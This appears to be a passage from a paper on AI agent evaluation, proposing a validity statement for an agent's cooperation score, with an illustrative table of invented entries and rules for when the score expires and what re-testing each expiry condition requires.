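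*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) adds that the conditions should specify which signals count as a warning and how much of the validation to repeat. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format for AI evaluations, asks who maintains an evaluation, how they track its versions and when they will retire it. A validity statement for agent Y could combine these proposals:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
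| Dates | Games played in January; behaviour in deployment observed from February to April |
| Focal agent | Exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and hosting software |
| Counterpart mix | 90% cooperative partners and 10% exploiters, by interactions, with a definition of each type |
| Platform | Name, rules in force, and what agents can see about each other |
| Response profile | Cooperates 95% of the time with cooperative partners and 10% with exploiters, with the number of games for each |
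| Score and validity | Score of 0.865; observed cooperation rate; correlation across agents, with its uncertainty interval |
| Expiry | Four months after the games, or earlier if 5% of interactions change type or involve a new type, the platform changes its rules, or the operator updates the agent |
| Maintainer | Who checks these conditions and issues a new statement |

In this example, the score's validity period starts when the games are played, so the score would expire at about the time the deployment check ended. A tester could avoid this by shortening the check or by publishing early results.

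The statement should also specify a response to each expiry condition, because not all of them require a full study. Reweighting is enough when only the mix of known types changes. A new type or rule requires more games, and an update to the agent requires a new profile. Reaching the expiry date requires a new comparison with behaviour in deployment, even if nothing else appears to have changed.
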